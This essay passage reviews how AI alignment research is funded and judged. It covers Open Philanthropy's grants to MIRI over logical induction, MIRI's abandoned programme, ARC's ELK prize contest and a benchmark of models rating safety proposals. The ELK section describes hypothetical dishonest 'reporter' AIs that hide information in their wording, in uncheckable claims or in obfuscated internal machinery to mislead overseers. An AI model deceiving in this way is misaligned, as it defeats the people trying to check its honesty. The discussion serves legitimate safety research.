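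Soares told Open Philanthropy that *Asymptotic Convergence* was exciting mostly in the context of *Inductive Coherence*, and that he thought of the two papers as a single result. Reviewers who read only one of them could easily miss the connection, but one adviser noticed it. After listing reasons to doubt that *Inductive Coherence* would help with safety, this adviser wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting and might lead to something.

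MIRI did not always judge its work better than the reviewers did. Soares had expected no serious technical flaws. When a reviewer found gaps in the proofs, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Soares had also given the paper that reviewers liked best only a 10% chance of a good response.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as progress. Reviewers complained that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* was hopelessly slow, with a doubly exponential running time. Soares replied that earlier descriptions of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so any running time was an improvement. The reviewers' complaint is fair if the aim is to help someone who must decide soon. Soares was comparing the algorithm with other idealised theories, which had never been judged on speed.

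A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains that this was largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

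Most of the advisers still leaned towards scepticism, but Open Philanthropy had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is a reasonable basis for a grant, because a funder with many grants can accept that most of them will fail. But relying on the most enthusiastic reviewer is risky, since the more experts a funder asks, the more likely it is that one of them will be enthusiastic. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

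Logical induction was a clear success by the standards of theory, and it came partly from results that looked weak. But the review that led to the larger grant couldn't establish whether it had made any AI system safer.

### MIRI's judgments of its own research

By 2017 MIRI had moved its main effort to a new programme, which looked for practical foundations for AI that people could align with their goals, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. In December 2019 MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress". A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work.

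He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Each would have very different implications for anyone thinking of trying again. MIRI had kept most of the research private, so its announcement gave outsiders almost nothing to work with, whereas an impossibility theorem at least lists the conditions that conflict.

Soares's reason for stopping was partly that powerful AI might arrive before such slow work could help. In that case, he thought, the researchers should look for something faster even if the theory was sound. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the programme. MIRI acknowledged that a rescue might work, but it would take time away from finding a better plan.

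This verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. In its next strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

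The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised its "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. A reader objected that the pause in AI development MIRI was campaigning for would be valuable only if somebody used the extra time to solve the remaining problems. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf was glad that agent foundations research existed, but said that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in that particular field to keep funding it. Another reader drafted an open letter against the split but then decided that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda.

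Opinions inside MIRI still differ. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Their praise is compatible with the leaders' decision, because good research can arrive too late to be useful.

The decision by MIRI's leaders also fits what Open Philanthropy's advisers had said in 2016 about short timelines and deep learning. But it only weakly supports the advisers' overall judgment, because they thought other technical approaches to safety were more promising, while MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most of those too.

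### Paying for new kinds of failure

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's organisation, used a much narrower standard. It offered prizes for ways to train the "reporter" described earlier, the part of an AI that answers questions about what the AI knows. ARC didn't require a full solution, because every method it had thought of failed in some imaginable case. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. A sufficiently promising idea that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000. Entrants could also win by supplying a new counterexample.

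ARC received 197 proposals and awarded no $50,000 prizes. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

One group of entries proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI found its answers useful, on the theory that true answers carry more information than guesses about what people would believe. But a dishonest reporter could encode information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC thought this strategy would almost always be available, so it gave only an honourable mention to entries that the strategy defeated.

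Other entrants blocked the trick by restricting the wording and requiring the reporter's answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these entries, ARC had to imagine a reporter that encodes information in claims people can't check, such as claims about events on the dark side of the Moon. This counterexample required a more pessimistic assumption about the world, so the entries won prizes even though ARC still thought they failed.

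Another group of entrants tried to detect a dishonest reporter by looking for machinery that predicts human beliefs. ARC replied with a counterexample from cryptography, in which the reporter might contain an obfuscated version of that machinery. ARC noted that many people think indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

The rule was harder to apply when a counterexample was nearly the same as an old one. Some entries let the reporter choose which parts of the AI's internal state to read. The counterexample to these entries was technically new but had exactly the same structure as a known one. ARC wasn't sure whether such entries deserved a prize, but most had other ingredients that required a more complex reply. This suggests a weakness in the rule, because adding ingredients makes an old counterexample less likely to fit exactly, even if the proposal is no closer to a solution.

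The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, but they could still serve a major purpose of the contest, which was to help newcomers understand the problem. People outside technical research could also meet the standard. Holden Karnofsky, who as head of Open Philanthropy had helped decide the 2016 grant to MIRI, would have won $15,000 in an early round, but ARC ruled him out because he was on its board.

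A contest like this needs a list of known failures that both entrants and judges accept. The shutdown problem probably has such a list by now, made up of Thornley's conditions and the recorded faults of utility indifference. The contest would be much harder to run for a question like "What is an agent?", because nobody agrees on what a successful answer has to do.

### What agreement with experts measures

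AI models do not yet seem to be a good source of extra opinions on AI safety proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals in 92 pairs and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

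With only 92 pairs, small differences in score mean little. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. The best model's 60% is at the edge of that range, and the best of several scores is more likely to be lucky than a single one. A score somewhat below 50% also doesn't show that a model judges worse than chance. The estimate for humans is too high to be explained by chance, so the labels do seem to contain something that people can recognise and models mostly can't.

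The labels record what experts preferred, and nobody knows yet which of the proposals will turn out to be valuable. A model that always agreed with the experts would also share their mistakes. One trained on the outside reviews from 2016 would have learned to give low marks to the two papers that led to logical induction. Even humans are expected to disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, so matching them perfectly may not be the right target.

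A better test would compare early judgments with what later researchers did with the work. Soares hoped in 2016 that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would eventually make its mathematical intuitions easier to judge. The comparison takes years and has its own bias, because a result that nobody funds has little chance to prove useful. Funders who have to decide now may benefit from asking reviewers to judge correctness, difficulty and relevance separately, as Open Philanthropy did, and from showing them related results together.

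### When proving something is the cheap part

How hard a result would be for someone else to derive is much less informative now than it was in 2016. AI models have proved theorems that experts had failed to prove, and a small variant of a problem may take them an afternoon. Difficulty was never a good measure of a result's value, but it used to show that someone had spent scarce effort on the problem, probably for a reason.

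Yudkowsky had already objected to this measure before the 2016 reviews. In an email that Soares published with his comments, he argued that a difficult-looking proof from MIRI was a sign that its researchers were still confused about the subject. He thought the ideas that would eventually make AI safe would look simple in hindsight. His example of progress was Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference, which "completely failed to work" but gave people a definite problem to solve, where previously they had joked that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch.

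An invented example shows how faster proofs change the choice of problems. Suppose a researcher needs one week to choose a variant of a failed problem and understand the answer, and four weeks to prove or refute it. The researcher can finish ten variants in a 50-week year. If an AI model can prove or refute each variant in one working day, the researcher can finish about 42. Choosing and understanding then take up most of the time, so even instant proofs would raise the total only to 50.

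A bad choice also wastes much less time, 1.2 weeks instead of five, so it makes sense to try variants that would once have looked too unlikely to work. The stricter version of the natural latents theorem, which Claude refuted, is a good example. But people had to decide which weaker statement would still be useful.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. The argument applies at least as strongly to agent foundations, where researchers often pose a formal problem to find out whether they have the right definition. A proof that nobody understands may settle the formal problem without helping them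 decide whether the definition is right.

One good reply is that understanding can come after the proof. Other researchers quickly found simpler versions of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and of Claude's 3SUM algorithm. However, these were famous problems with many experts ready to work on them. Agent foundations has far fewer people, and Lorell never wrote out his proof about natural latents in prose.

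The other reply is that people sometimes only need to know whether a statement is true, as Wentworth and Lorell did to justify their cleaner definition. An unreadable proof is then nearly as good as a readable one, and an unreadable refutation can save months of work on a false conjecture. So a funder can reasonably pay for readable or unreadable results, but should ask the researcher beforehand which the next step requires.

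Prizes may need more changes than grants. ARC struggled to judge 197 proposals consistently and said it didn't have time to correct its mistakes. If entrants can use AI to generate thousands of variations, paying for any proposal that requires a new counterexample will reward small changes made only to avoid the old ones. Judges could instead require entrants to find the flaw in their own proposal and explain which other proposals the same flaw would defeat. ARC's rules already allowed such entries.
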